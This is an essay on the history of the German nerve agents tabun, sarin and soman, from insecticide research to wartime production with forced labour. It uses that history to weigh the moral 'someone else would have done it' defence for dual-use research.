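# Organophosphate insecticides, nerve agents and the "someone else would have done it" defence

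## What organophosphates are and what the defence claims

Organophosphates are a large family of man-made phosphorus compounds. Many are insecticides, and a few are nerve agents, the most lethal chemical weapons any country has produced. German chemists found the first nerve agents in the 1930s while looking for ways to kill crop pests, and British insecticide research led to a second group of them in the 1950s.

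The replaceability defence is the claim that a person is excused, or did nothing wrong, because somebody else would have done the same thing. People give it for many kinds of harmful work, from selling arms to publishing dangerous research. Whether it helps the insecticide chemists depends partly on which laboratories were doing similar work and when, and partly on ethics.

### How organophosphates act on insects and people

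Manufacturers use organophosphates in flame retardants, lubricants and fuel additives as well as insecticides, and vets use them against ticks and fleas, according to the review *Mechanisms of Organophosphate Toxicity and the Role of Acetylcholinesterase Inhibition*. The toxic ones act mainly by inhibiting one enzyme, acetylcholinesterase.

A nerve cell signals to another nerve cell, a muscle or a gland by releasing a small molecule, acetylcholine, which crosses the gap between them and sets off an impulse. The enzyme acetylcholinesterase then clears the acetylcholine away, which ends the signal, as Cotton (2018) explains in *What are nerve agents*. An organophosphate blocks this enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and the muscles, glands and nerves keep receiving a signal that should have ended.

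This kills insects, but its effect on people depends on the dose. The *Chlorpyrifos Fact Sheet* from NPIC, a US public information service, covers a common organophosphate insecticide. It lists a runny nose, tears, sweating and nausea as signs of a small exposure, and convulsions, paralysis and difficulty breathing as signs of a severe one. The poison binds to the enzyme permanently, so the body has to make more enzyme, and the effects can last for days or weeks.

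A compound made to kill insects can kill people because insects and people both depend on this enzyme. NPIC says chlorpyrifos affects people "the same way it affects the target pest". Ordinary pesticides kill people on a large scale. *Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* cites a World Health Organization estimate from 1990 of about 20,000 accidental deaths a year, and a later review that put suicides by pesticide at 110,000 to 168,000 a year. Both figures cover pesticides of every kind, and the first rests on data from the 1980s.

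A nerve agent is a chemical weapon that kills by blocking this same enzyme. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a toxic chemical is a banned weapon depends largely on its intended purpose. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, by the OPCW, the body that oversees the treaty, calls this the general purpose criterion.

Insecticide research of this sort is dual-use research, which is done for a benign purpose but has results that can also be used to cause serious harm. Thomas Douglas's *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* describes the dilemma this can create for a scientist deciding whether to produce or publish something with both good and bad uses. The scientist cannot remove the risk of the bad use without making the good use less likely, so the right choice is unclear. Funders and policymakers can face the same dilemma.

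### The defence, step by step

In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that Britain could shut down its defence industry if it wished, but that the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Applied to a chemist, the argument in full runs:

1. The chemist's research contributed to a harm.
2. If the chemist had not done the research, somebody else would have done it.
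3. The other person's research would have led to the same harm.
4. A person does wrong by contributing to a harm only if the harm would not have happened without that contribution.
5. Therefore the chemist did nothing wrong.

Some people who use this defence grant that the work was wrong and argue only that it should be excused. In their version, "deserves blame" replaces "does wrong" in steps 4 and 5.

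Steps 2 and 3 are claims about what would have happened. If both are true, the chemist's counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act) is zero. Step 4 is a moral principle, so historical evidence cannot establish it. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short essay that takes Blair's remark as its example, rejects the principle by pointing to torturers and death camps. Almost anyone who took part in those atrocities could truthfully have said that someone else would have taken their place, so step 4 would excuse almost all of them.

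The essay goes too far, though, in claiming that even theories which judge acts by their consequences cannot support the defence. On the usual version of these theories, as Thomas Douglas summarises it, an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. If refusing would have changed nothing, refusing was no better. One major school of ethics can therefore support the defence, provided that steps 2 and 3 are true.

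The defence also has some support in ordinary judgement. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people how responsible a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor each were for a ship that needed all three trades. Participants gave less credit to a craftsperson the village could easily have replaced, and they judged gears in a machine in much the same way. Nobody thinks a gear can be guilty, so participants were probably rating how much each contributor caused the outcome rather than moral fault. The outcomes in these experiments were also all good, though Wu and Gerstenberg expect the pattern to hold for blame. They cite a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people accepted money for the death of a mouse when trading in a market than when deciding alone.

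### Three forms of the defence

The argument above, that "my act made no difference", holds only if a substitute would have done the same work at the same time with the same result, and in practice nobody can be sure of that. Thomas Douglas treats this as a matter of probability, imagining a project on a flu virus with a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000. If nobody else could do the work, the project saves 2,500 lives on average and loses 5,000, a net loss of 2,500. But if somebody else might do it, both the vaccine and the attack remain possible even if the scientist declines.

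How much the defence helps depends on *q*, the chance that another team would produce the same knowledge with the same consequences. If the scientist declines, the expected loss is 2,500 × *q* lives, and going ahead adds 2,500 × (1 − *q*). With *q* at 0.9, the scientist who goes ahead is still responsible for an expected 250 extra deaths. That number falls to zero only when *q* is 1.

Someone who says "It would only have come a little later" concedes that the act made a difference but claims the difference was small. That difference is called acceleration, the time by which an act brings forward something that would have happened anyway. How much it matters depends on what happens in the interval. A weapon that arrives three years early may arrive in time for a war, or before others have prepared a defence against it.

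Somebody who says "better me than somebody worse" is claiming to have improved matters. MacAskill (2014), *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, shows how to calculate the improvement. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, the worker's difference is one life a week, not ten. MacAskill applies the same subtraction to controversial work, including jobs in the arms industry, though not to careers such as that of a hit man or a concentration camp guard. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a choice of this kind for George, a chemist offered a weapons job that a keener rival would otherwise take. The "somebody worse" claim needs evidence about a particular rival, and evidence that the person who took the job did hold back. It also conflicts with "my act made no difference", because the substitute cannot have been both worse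 and just the same.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours did much to popularise this style of reasoning, but has become wary of it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns that anyone who uses replaceability to argue that their impact is low needs a much more detailed analysis than people usually offer.

### Three questions

The defence combines three questions that need separate answers: whether others would have done the work, when they would have done it and who they would have been, and whether any of this excuses the person who did it.

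Historians can make progress on whether someone else would have made a discovery, when, and who it would have been. Patents and laboratory records show how close rivals were, and the strongest evidence is multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups make the same finding independently. Deciding whether this excuses the actual discoverer takes a moral argument, however good the records are. Courts in English-speaking countries make a similar distinction. Wu and Gerstenberg point out that lawyers ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act to settle causation, and what a "reasonable person" would have done to settle whether the defendant was careless. A driver who runs a red light is careless whether or not the next driver would have run it too.

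### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable uses

The best-known account of how the "reasonable person" test applies to research is Heather Douglas's *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003). Douglas argues that scientists are responsible for the uses they intend and for some they do not. For the unintended uses, she borrows two terms from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person who knows of an unreasonable risk and goes ahead anyway is reckless, and a person who does not know of the risk but should is negligent. Suppose somebody burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads. They were reckless if they knew it might spread and negligent if that never occurred to them, but they are responsible for the damage either way.

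A scientist may therefore be to blame for uses of research that were intended, foreseen or merely foreseeable, but not for uses that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Scientists are not automatically to blame for what they foresee, because some risks are worth taking. Heather Douglas gives the example of speeding through a city to get an injured person to hospital.

Heather Douglas thinks it is easier to say how much foresight is fair to expect of scientists than of most people, because scientists work in close communities and constantly discuss what their results might lead to. What colleagues were saying at the time is good evidence of what a given scientist should have noticed.

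The physicist Percy Bridgman argued forcefully in 1947 for an older, opposing view, that science is too valuable for scientists to carry such burdens. Heather Douglas replies that knowledge does not outrank everything else, since nobody would hand over children for chemical tests, however much biology might gain. Outsiders are also badly placed to spot the dangers. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, Hans Bethe, a physicist on the project, checked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight. If scientists refused this kind of duty, somebody else would have to supervise every decision they made, and they would lose the freedom that Bridgman prized.

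This account requires only "some kind of causal connection" between the scientist and the harm, and a replaceable scientist still has one. But Feinberg's reckless person *creates* an unreasonable risk, so a chemist might answer that the risk already existed because rivals were about to make the same discovery. The strength of that answer depends on the evidence about the rivals. In a later essay on Upworthy Science, *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, Heather Douglas holds that those who release a virus on the public would be the most to blame, but that the scientists whose work they used may be blameworthy too, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee.

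### What a chemist of 1930 could foresee

A chemist in 1930 knew that poison gas was a weapon. Armies had used it widely in the First World War, often using chemicals that industry already made in peacetime. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 forbade Germany to make, import or possess chemical weapons. States signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it entered into force on 8 February 1928. Its preamble, in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, declares that "the general opinion of the civilized world" had condemned gas warfare.

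The Protocol banned only the use of gas. States could still develop, make and stockpile it, and many reserved the right to answer a gas attack in kind, as Zanders (2025) shows in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Governments had already given up on controlling research. In 1920 military advisers to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, called a ban on laboratory research out of the question, and in 1922 a committee at the Washington naval conference agreed that nobody could prohibit, restrict or supervise such research. The League's Assembly also asked, in 1921, whether to appeal to scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas, on the theory that states would be less tempted to use a weapon everybody understood. A League committee of intellectuals could think of no way to persuade the scientists, and the idea lapsed.

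The League's experts also tried to predict what chemists might find. In their 1924 report, they warned that a hostile country with a large chemical industry could research new poisons in secret, make them in ordinary chemical works and attack without warning. They thought substances that would harm the body in wholly new ways were possible but unlikely. The League never officially released the report, so it is better evidence of what well-informed chemists expected than of what others had read.

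By Heather Douglas's test, an insecticide chemist in 1930 could have foreseen that an army might be interested in any very poisonous compound. Even the League's own experts did not expect a new kind of weapon that attacked the nerves. Such a weapon became much easier to foresee once German researchers found that tiny amounts of their new insecticides were making people ill.

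## From insecticide research to a military secret, 1932–1939

### A published warning

The first clear description of organophosphate poisoning in people came in 1932, when Willy Lange, who taught chemistry at the University of Berlin, and his doctoral student Gerda von Krueger published a paper about some organophosphates they had made. *Toxicity of phosphor esters* (Petroianu, 2010) gives an English version of their short passage on what happened to people who breathed the fumes. The fumes smelled pleasant, but after a few minutes people felt pressure in the throat and had difficulty breathing. Then their consciousness clouded, their vision blurred and their eyes became so sensitive that light hurt them. The effects took several hours to wear off. Lange and von Krueger thought the compounds themselves were to blame, rather than their breakdown products, and noted that very small amounts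 were enough.

In the 1850s Philippe de Clermont and Wladimir Moschnin, two students of the Paris chemist Adolphe Wurtz, each made the same highly poisonous organophosphate. De Clermont tasted it and missed the danger, recording only a burning taste and a peculiar smell. Petroianu treats their work as independent, but they shared a teacher and had probably met before they came to Paris. Anyone who uses multiple discovery to argue that a finding was bound to happen has to allow for such links. Moschnin would still have made the compound if de Clermont had not, but both discoveries may have depended on Wurtz.

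Neither Lange nor von Krueger made a career in weapons research. Von Krueger took her doctorate in 1933 and later spent more than twenty years on the staff of a journal that summarised other chemists' papers. In 1937 the education ministry withdrew Lange's right to teach, under the regime's race policies. He ran a research department at the Düsseldorf firm Henkel for two years, then escaped with his wife Lilli, also a chemist, through Canada to the United States.

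Their paper matters here because of what it allowed other chemists to foresee. Heather Douglas's test is based on what a scientist's colleagues were saying at the time, and from 1932 any German chemist could read that traces of certain organophosphates made people seriously ill. That was a clear warning to anyone planning to handle such compounds or sell them to farmers, but a weaker one about war, since the people affected recovered the same day and the paper described their symptoms in only a few lines. British chemists who returned to the same compounds during the war paid more attention to those symptoms.

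### Why IG Farben wanted new insecticides

IG Farben, Germany's largest chemical company, was formed in 1925 when Bayer and several other firms merged. In 1934 it began looking for new kinds of insecticide and put Gerhard Schrader, a 31-year-old chemist, in charge. That date comes from the most careful account of the early work, a 1971 history of chemical weapons by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. SIPRI describes the project as one of many like it. Chemical companies had grown quickly after the First World War, and their new laboratories made large numbers of unfamiliar compounds in the hope that some would sell. IG Farben also wanted new insecticides because several common ones came from plants grown abroad and the Nazi government wanted to cut imports.

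Popular accounts differ. According to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* (2017), Schrader was given the task in late 1938, to deal with weevils in German fields and orchards. That date cannot be right, because he had made tabun, the first nerve agent, almost two years earlier. Lockwood, a historian of insects in warfare, writes that the Nazi high command ordered the research because it feared that the Allies would use Colorado potato beetles as a weapon. But in 1934 there was no war and there were no Allies. Lockwood's starting date of 1935 is easier to explain, because Schrader moved on to organophosphates that year after trying other kinds of compound.

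According to SIPRI, IG Farben was looking for something to sell to farmers, and the army had no part in the project until 1937. If the army had commissioned it, everyone on the project would have known from the start that the military was interested.

Even so, a chemist who found a strong poison in 1934 had good reason to expect military attention. SIPRI notes that some countries had formal or informal arrangements for passing poisonous compounds from industry to their gas warfare laboratories. Academic discoveries could reach the military too. Two American university chemists came across a group of powerful irritants in 1928. In 1934 a Dutch writer suggested that armies might want them, and the British gas warfare establishment examined them that year. One of the irritants eventually became the tear gas CS.

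While Schrader was testing one early family of compounds on insects, a team in Warsaw, apparently connected with Polish gas warfare research, was studying the same family as poisons. One of its members fled to Britain after the German invasion and continued the work there. This gives some support to the claim that others were doing similar work, but only in a general way, because these compounds were not organophosphates and SIPRI does not record that the Warsaw team found a nerve agent.

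### Tabun and the first poisonings

Schrader's first organophosphate killed insects, and IG Farben patented it in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. Schrader then made many related compounds. Some looked promising against sap-sucking insects, and the firm applied for patents on those as well. On 23 December 1936 Schrader first made tabun. It killed every aphid on the test plants, and in January 1937 Schrader began testing how the firm might manufacture it.

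Schrader and an assistant poisoned themselves during this work. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Schrader recalled that the first sign was an "inexplicable" dimming of their eyesight under artificial light. Schrader could hardly read by electric light or drive home after work. Then the two men had trouble breathing, and they needed three weeks to recover.

Lockwood says that they took the poison deliberately, to find out what it would do to factory workers and farmers. Meyer and Thippeswamy (2025), in *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, say instead that Schrader had spilled a drop. López-Muñoz, Álamo and colleagues (2008), in *The development of neurotoxic agents as chemical weapons*, also describe accidental contamination, and say that chance played the main part in the whole discovery. An accident seems more likely, because a chemist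 who had deliberately taken a poison would have been watching for symptoms and would have had less reason to call the first one "inexplicable".

A deliberate test would mean that Schrader already suspected tabun was dangerous to people, whereas after an accident Schrader may have learned this only from the symptoms. Either way, some warning was available beforehand. Lange and von Krueger had published theirs, and IG Farben's own hygiene laboratory had found that one of Schrader's earlier compounds, from a different family, was poisonous to warm-blooded animals. A substance that poisoned animals was a promising lead for an insecticide, and SIPRI thinks the laboratory's finding encouraged Schrader to keep looking among similar substances.

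Until then Schrader had chosen which compounds to pursue, within a programme set by the firm. He could have dropped this line altogether, or looked for relatives of tabun that killed insects and were safer for people. Neither would have been much of a sacrifice, since research chemists abandon most compounds. Lockwood writes that during their recovery the two men accepted that tabun was too poisonous to sell as an insecticide. Schrader kept working on organophosphates, which was reasonable if he thought they could still yield useful insecticides. Some of them did sell well after the war.

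Pursuing tabun up to this point looks careless at worst. In Feinberg's terms, a chemist who had never read the 1932 paper might have been negligent about laboratory safety, but there is very little evidence of recklessness about war.

### The duty to report

A 1935 decree required Germans to report inventions of possible military importance to the War Ministry. In May 1937 the army's weapons office received a sample of tabun.

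It is not certain who decided to send it. Lockwood writes that Schrader "understood the strategic implications" and told the army. Meyer and Thippeswamy put the duty on IG Farben, and *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* also says that the firm informed the army. The second version is more plausible because Schrader was an employee, the compound belonged to the company, and the company had patents pending and a legal department. But the firm could hardly have prepared a report without the compound's inventor, so Schrader probably took part.

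The people involved knew a good deal about what the army might do. Despite the Treaty of Versailles, the army had kept up secret gas research through the 1920s, partly in collaboration with the Soviet Union. After 1933 the Nazi government expanded this work until its three main centres employed more than a thousand people. One of them, in the citadel at Spandau in Berlin, was called a gas protection laboratory but also worked on new weapons. López-Muñoz and colleagues describe a network that the government built between universities, the chemical industry and the military. Much of this was secret, but the managers of a firm as large as IG Farben must have known something about it.

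In 1935 and 1936 Italy, which had joined the Geneva Protocol, dropped mustard gas on the Ethiopian army, and the League of Nations did not stop it. Lockwood argues that the German leadership concluded that a government could use gas against some opponents without much consequence. By May 1937, a chemist had less reason than in 1930 to hope that the Protocol would keep gas out of future wars.

By refusing to report, the company would have broken the law of a dictatorship on whose goodwill it depended heavily. It might not have been able to keep the secret, because several people already knew about the poisonings and the hygiene laboratory had been testing Schrader's compounds. It is hard to say what the government would have done to an offender, because the histories of tabun do not mention anyone who refused to report.

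The decree left IG Farben some discretion, because it covered inventions of *possible* military importance and somebody had to decide that tabun was one. The firm had already dropped tabun as an insecticide. It might have recorded it as one more failed product, too dangerous to make, and said nothing else. Four or five months passed between the poisonings and the arrival of the sample. That could reflect hesitation, but it could as easily be the time needed to test the compound and draw up patent claims. Many of the records that might settle the question are gone, because German military offices and chemical firms began destroying their papers on gas warfare in the autumn of 1944.

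The obvious excuse for reporting tabun is that the law required it. This argument from compulsion is separate from the replaceability defence, because a person under threat may be excused even if nobody else would have done the work. It also rests on different evidence, namely what the state would have done to Schrader or the firm rather than what other chemists would have discovered.

The replaceability defence is weak here. In May 1937 IG Farben had tabun and, as far as anyone has shown, no other laboratory did. If the firm had kept quiet, the army would have had to wait until another chemist made the same compound and noticed how toxic it was. This could have happened within a few years, particularly as related compounds had already been described in print.

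### A patent the army wanted to keep secret

A patent bars others from making or selling an invention for a fixed number of years, in return for a public description of it. Chemical companies need this protection at home and abroad because rivals can copy a successful product once chemists have worked out what it is. Under the international patent rules of the time, a company generally had one year after its first application to file in other countries and keep the original priority date, so IG Farben could not wait indefinitely to see what the army wanted.

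The army wanted to keep tabun secret, because an enemy who read a patent for it would learn that it existed and how to make it, and could begin preparing a defence and a supply of their own. The weapons office saw tabun's value at once, according to SIPRI, and the authorities made the patent applications covering it secret.

In *Kampfstoff-Forschung im Nationalsozialismus* (2005), the historian Florian Schmaltz treats the conflict over patenting tabun as a case of its own, that of a "dual use" product caught between the military and industry. Both sides had a real claim. IG Farben had paid for the research and still hoped to sell some of the related compounds. The army needed those compounds kept secret too, because a patent on a close relative could point a competent chemist towards tabun.

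The two sides ended up keeping only part of the work secret. IG Farben went ahead with its patent on Schrader's first organophosphate insecticide, and the British version was published in 1938. So while the German army was developing tabun, anyone in London could read about an earlier compound from the same broad family. The patent gave no hint of a weapon, but it was a second public clue, after the 1932 paper, that German chemists were interested in these substances.

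IG Farben faced a commercial form of Thomas Douglas's dual-use dilemma. Complete secrecy would have ended its chance of selling new insecticides abroad, and full publication would have made a weapon available to every army in Europe. The army's solution kept the tabun patent secret, which left the state as the only possible customer, so any money IG Farben could still hope to earn from tabun would come from the army.

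A patent examiner or a company lawyer could still have argued for withdrawing the tabun claims and publishing only those on the safer compounds. That would have left the firm's insecticide business largely intact, but by then the army already had the tabun sample and knew what it did.

### The demonstration in Berlin

The army summoned Schrader to Berlin to demonstrate tabun. According to Lockwood, a very small dose on the skin of a dog or a monkey shrank its pupils to pinpoints, then the animal vomited, convulsed and died, all within about fifteen minutes. The officers were impressed. The gases of the First World War took hours to kill, and tabun had almost no smell to warn its victims.

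Whatever Schrader had foreseen before, he had now watched officers evaluate the compound as a weapon, and the purpose of the work was plain. In Heather Douglas's terms, the military use had moved from foreseeable to foreseen, so judging his choice to continue no longer depended on what a careful chemist ought to have guessed.

The army no longer needed Schrader for tabun. SIPRI says that it began an extensive development programme, partly in university laboratories but mostly in its own establishments. IG Farben could have told its insecticide group to work on something else, and Schrader could have asked for a transfer. Neither SIPRI nor Lockwood records either happening. The firm would have lost some favour with a powerful customer. Schrader would probably have damaged his career and possibly drawn the suspicion of the authorities, although that is a guess based on the nature of the regime,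 not on evidence from this case.

"Somebody else would have done it" comes closest to the truth at this stage. Thomas Douglas uses *q* for the chance that others would get the same results. For the further development of tabun, *q* was close to 1 once the army had the sample, because army chemists would have gone ahead whatever Schrader did. For handing tabun over, *q* was much lower. Schrader and IG Farben had become replaceable largely because of what they had already done. They could fairly say afterwards that the work no longer depended on them, but this does not excuse handing tabun over.

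The word "summoned" doesn't show much, either, because an employee of a large German company in 1937 could not easily ignore an invitation from the army. Attending one demonstration was a small act, but it was more serious to go back to the laboratory and keep making compounds of the same family, knowing where any unusually poisonous one would go.

### The new laboratory

Lockwood writes that after the demonstration the military moved Schrader to a new laboratory at Elberfeld, with excellent equipment and no interruptions, to continue his research on organophosphates. According to SIPRI, IG Farben had been running the insecticide search from Elberfeld since 1934. Meyer and Thippeswamy, like Lockwood, place the discovery of tabun at Leverkusen, about thirty kilometres away. Schrader more likely started at Leverkusen and moved later, because SIPRI describes the organisation in general terms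 and the hygiene laboratory that tested his compounds was at Elberfeld. Elberfeld was an IG Farben site, so the firm must have agreed to the move even if the army asked for it.

Accepting the laboratory was the choice Schrader was least compelled to make. The 1935 decree required people to report what they had found, but not to look for more or move to a better laboratory to do so. He could have stayed in Leverkusen on ordinary insecticide work, or asked to return to other branches of chemistry. Emigration was possible in principle but hard. Lange, a senior chemist with strong reasons to leave, needed two years to get out.

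Frank, Forman and Cole-Hamilton (2017), in *Chemical Weapons*, contrast chemists who worked on weapons deliberately with those who became entangled "involuntarily like Schrader" in political pressure, economic interests and professional ambition. "Involuntarily" is a fair word for the discovery itself, but it fits the later steps less well. Political pressure comes from outside, and an employer's economic interests mostly do too, but professional ambition is the chemist's own motive. A chemist who takes a laboratory because it is superb has made a choice, even under a dictatorship.

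After the war, British intelligence tried to recruit Schrader for chemical weapons work, but Schrader declined and went on working for Bayer, according to the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, a health research network. Schrader could refuse such work when another job was waiting and no dictatorship was involved, but this does not show that Schrader wanted to refuse in 1937, because Germany's defeat had since given German chemists new reasons to stay away from weapons.

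### Sarin

In 1938 Schrader found a second nerve agent, sarin, and called its toxicity "astonishingly high". Lockwood and Meyer and Thippeswamy both give that date, as does Schmaltz in a 2015 interview with the German chemistry magazine Nachrichten aus der Chemie. SIPRI says only that Schrader had found it by 1939. The army's laboratory at Spandau received a sample and quickly began developing it.

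Sarin makes the replaceability defence harder to judge. It counts against the defence that Schrader discovered sarin before any army chemist did, although the army had by then known about tabun for a year or so and had university laboratories working on it. But other chemists could clearly extend the family. In 1944 the Nobel laureate Richard Kuhn found a third agent, soman, while studying tabun and sarin for the army, though he had both of Schrader's compounds to start from and this was six years after sarin. If Schrader had stopped in 1937, somebody in the army's programme might well have reached sarin, perhaps during the war, but nothing shows that they would have done so by 1938. The defence that best fits this evidence is that sarin would have come only a little later, though how much later is quite uncertain.

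Sources also disagree about the names of the two agents. The Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons* derives tabun from *Tabu*, the German for "taboo", and says that army researchers chose the name because the compound was so potent. The article that misdates Schrader's commission gives the same account. Lockwood says that Schrader chose the name and that its origin is lost. Meyer and Thippeswamy say only that the name came later. The taboo story is plausible as wordplay, but none of these accounts supports it with a document from the 1930s, so Lockwood's caution about the name's meaning is more justified. There is not enough evidence to decide whether Schrader or the army coined it.

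Sarin is an acronym of surnames. Accounts agree that the S stands for Schrader and the A for Otto Ambros, a senior IG Farben chemist and manager. In the best-supported version, the other two are Gerhard Ritter and Hans-Jürgen von der Linde. Many popular accounts replace Ritter with a "Rüdiger", spelled several ways and usually given no first name, which suggests that the writers copied one another. Lockwood calls the four the key scientists in the discovery, which may be too generous to Ambros, whose importance to nerve agents lay in organising production. The name honours a weapons project and the people who ran it, so whoever chose it probably did not think of sarin as an insecticide.

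### When the research became weapons work

Tabun and Schrader moved from insecticide research to weapons work at different times. By the end of January 1937, Schrader and the assistant had decided that tabun was too poisonous for farmers. It then had no intended use until May, when the army received the sample and decided to develop it as a weapon. The general purpose criterion, which the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted more than fifty years later, would also date the change to May, because only the intended use of tabun had changed since January.

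The change in Schrader's own research is harder to date, because Schrader never stopped looking for compounds that killed insects without killing farmers, and later found some that the firm could sell. But after May 1937 the army wanted the compounds from the same experiments that were too poisonous for farmers, which had previously counted as failures. Sarin was the first to go through this arrangement from beginning to end. Schrader's work from the move to Elberfeld onwards is best described as both insecticide research and weapons research, and Schrader knew it was both.

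In 1939 the army set up a small plant at Munster-Lager, in northern Germany, to make enough tabun for field trials, and began planning a full-scale factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia.

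## Wartime production and the decision not to use nerve agents, 1939–1945

### The order to build a factory

On 7 September 1939, six days after Germany invaded Poland, the army high command ordered three IG Farben directors, Heinrich Hörlein, Fritz ter Meer and Otto Ambros, to build a factory for tabun. The plan to put it at Dyhernfurth, now Brzeg Dolny in Poland, dates from 12 December. Ambros gave the dates of the order and the plan when he testified at the American trial of the company's managers after the war. Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal* reproduces the transcript.

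The state owned the factory and was its only customer, so Dyhernfurth could not make a profit. A leasing company called Anorgana ran it, with army officials and IG Farben men sharing the board and Ambros as unpaid manager. In another part of the transcript at Mazal Library, Ambros said that IG Farben refused on principle to make poison gas in its own works, which German firms had done in the First World War, so the state had to build new ones.

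BASF, which was part of IG Farben during the war, states in *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* that IG Farben produced tabun and sarin at Dyhernfurth through Anorgana. Paul Hebert, one of the trial judges, wrote in an opinion printed with the judgment (US Military Tribunal Nuremberg, *The IG Farben Trial*, 1948) that IG Farben was responsible for over 75 per cent of planned poison gas capacity when the war began and an estimated 90 per cent by December 1942. He also quoted a witness named Zeidelhack, who said that the army could not have carried out its chemical projects without the company's experience and initiative.

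On that evidence, the army could not have replaced IG Farben, but it could have replaced Ambros, because two other directors had received the same order and the company employed thousands of chemists. Each director could claim, perhaps truthfully, that somebody else would have done his part, but that defence does not apply to the company as a whole.

### The prisoners at Dyhernfurth

Production at Dyhernfurth began in 1942. WW2 Aerial Recon Studies' *The Dyhernfurth Chemical Weapons Plant, Poland* describes two camps beside the works, both branches of the Gross-Rosen concentration camp. Prisoners in the smaller camp filled munitions with tabun. The larger camp opened in 1943 to supply labour for the plant's expansion. The prisoners were Poles, Jews and Soviet prisoners of war, according to the 45 Aid Society, which records the histories of child survivors who came to Britain after the war.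 Some of those children had worked at Dyhernfurth.

The prisoners had too little protective equipment, and tabun severely damaged the health of many. Accidents were frequent, and some killed German workers too. The historian Florian Schmaltz cites the testimony of a survivor, Tadeusz Karol, who had to enter the filling station without protective gear to check whether tabun had contaminated it. Karol collapsed, and an injection of atropine, which is used to treat nerve agent poisoning, saved his life.

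Guards also made prisoners travel with trainloads of tabun so that their collapse would reveal a leak, according to Distillations' *A Brief History of Chemical War* (2015). The magazine quotes Jonathan Tucker, author of a history of nerve agents, as saying that hundreds of forced labourers died there of exhaustion, malnutrition and poisoning. When the Red Army approached in February 1945, the Germans sent hundreds of prisoners to the Mauthausen camp on foot and in open wagons. Two-thirds of them froze to death, and the Gestapo killed the survivors to get rid of witnesses.

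Ambros knew that tabun production was dangerous. He told the court that in 1943 or 1944 he had proposed a welfare fund for Anorgana's employees because he feared a disaster. The fund he described would not have covered the prisoners, who were not employees.

### How much tabun Germany made

Distillations reports that Germany made almost 12,000 metric tons of tabun and loaded nearly all of it into munitions. Production lasted about two and a half years, averaging roughly 400 tons a month.

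In a popular article, *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas During WWII*, Pruitt (2017) also gives the total as 12,000 tons but wrongly calls all of it sarin. Germany had barely started to manufacture sarin. The Soviet troops who captured Dyhernfurth found a working-scale tabun plant but only a pilot plant for sarin.

von Hippel (2022), in an article on Churchill and chemical warfare, writes that Germany raised production to 12,000 tons *per month*. This figure covers every war gas that Germany made, including mustard gas and phosgene, so it does not contradict the usual total for tabun. It is probably a peak or a planned capacity rather than a steady rate. Thirty months at that rate would come to 360,000 tons, and von Hippel puts the combined stocks of both sides at the end of the war at half a million. Ambros also testified that in May 1943 Germany had less than half of what the General Staff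 wanted of most gases.

### Experiments on people

The German army tested war gases on soldiers and officer cadets. They officially volunteered and received between 5 and 100 Reichsmarks, though Schmaltz suspects that pressure from their comrades also influenced them. Some suffered from the effects for years.

Doctors and scientists working with the SS experimented on concentration camp prisoners, who had no choice. They burned prisoners with mustard gas at Sachsenhausen and Natzweiler, exposed others to phosgene in a gas chamber at Natzweiler, and made prisoners at Neuengamme drink water that the experimenters had poisoned and then treated. Several prisoners died at Natzweiler. All the camp experiments that Schmaltz documents used older gases, not nerve agents.

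IG Farben's laboratory research on nerve agents seems to have involved only animals and chemists who experimented on themselves. Schmaltz found no document showing forced experiments on people in an industrial laboratory, but this is only weak evidence that none took place, because many files did not survive the war and officials gave sensitive orders orally to keep them off paper.

The documents do not support two stories about tests on prisoners. Distillations reports that the Nazis used 20 Dyhernfurth prisoners in nerve agent experiments and that a quarter of them died. Schmaltz treats such reports as unconfirmed rumours. There is good evidence of accidents and emergency treatment at the factory, but none of controlled tests. Prisoners whom guards sent into a contaminated room could reasonably have believed that they were part of an experiment. The claim that the army's laboratory at Spandau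 tested gases on condemned men from a Berlin prison rests on one witness who had only heard about it.

Some scientists were willing to run tests that could kill. In February 1945 the group at Neuengamme proposed giving eight prisoners harmful doses of eight chemical agents, and expected that some might die. Himmler, the head of the SS, withdrew his approval on 16 February because of the military situation. Schmaltz knows of no earlier case in which Himmler refused to allow an experiment on camp prisoners.

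Post-war testimony is not a reliable substitute for the missing files. Wolfgang Wirth, who ran the army's institute for military toxicology, swore in 1947 that he had known nothing of experiments in the camps. Yet a report he signed in 1939 mentions "cases treated at Sachsenhausen", and in 1951, when he was working for Bayer, he admitted that he had visited the camp and seen the injured prisoners.

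### Richard Kuhn and soman

Richard Kuhn won the 1938 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on vitamins and related compounds, and directed a Heidelberg institute of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's leading research organisation. The army asked him to help find out why tabun and sarin were so deadly. Kuhn found that they block cholinesterase, the enzyme that ends nerve signals. During this work, in 1944, he discovered soman, the third German nerve agent.

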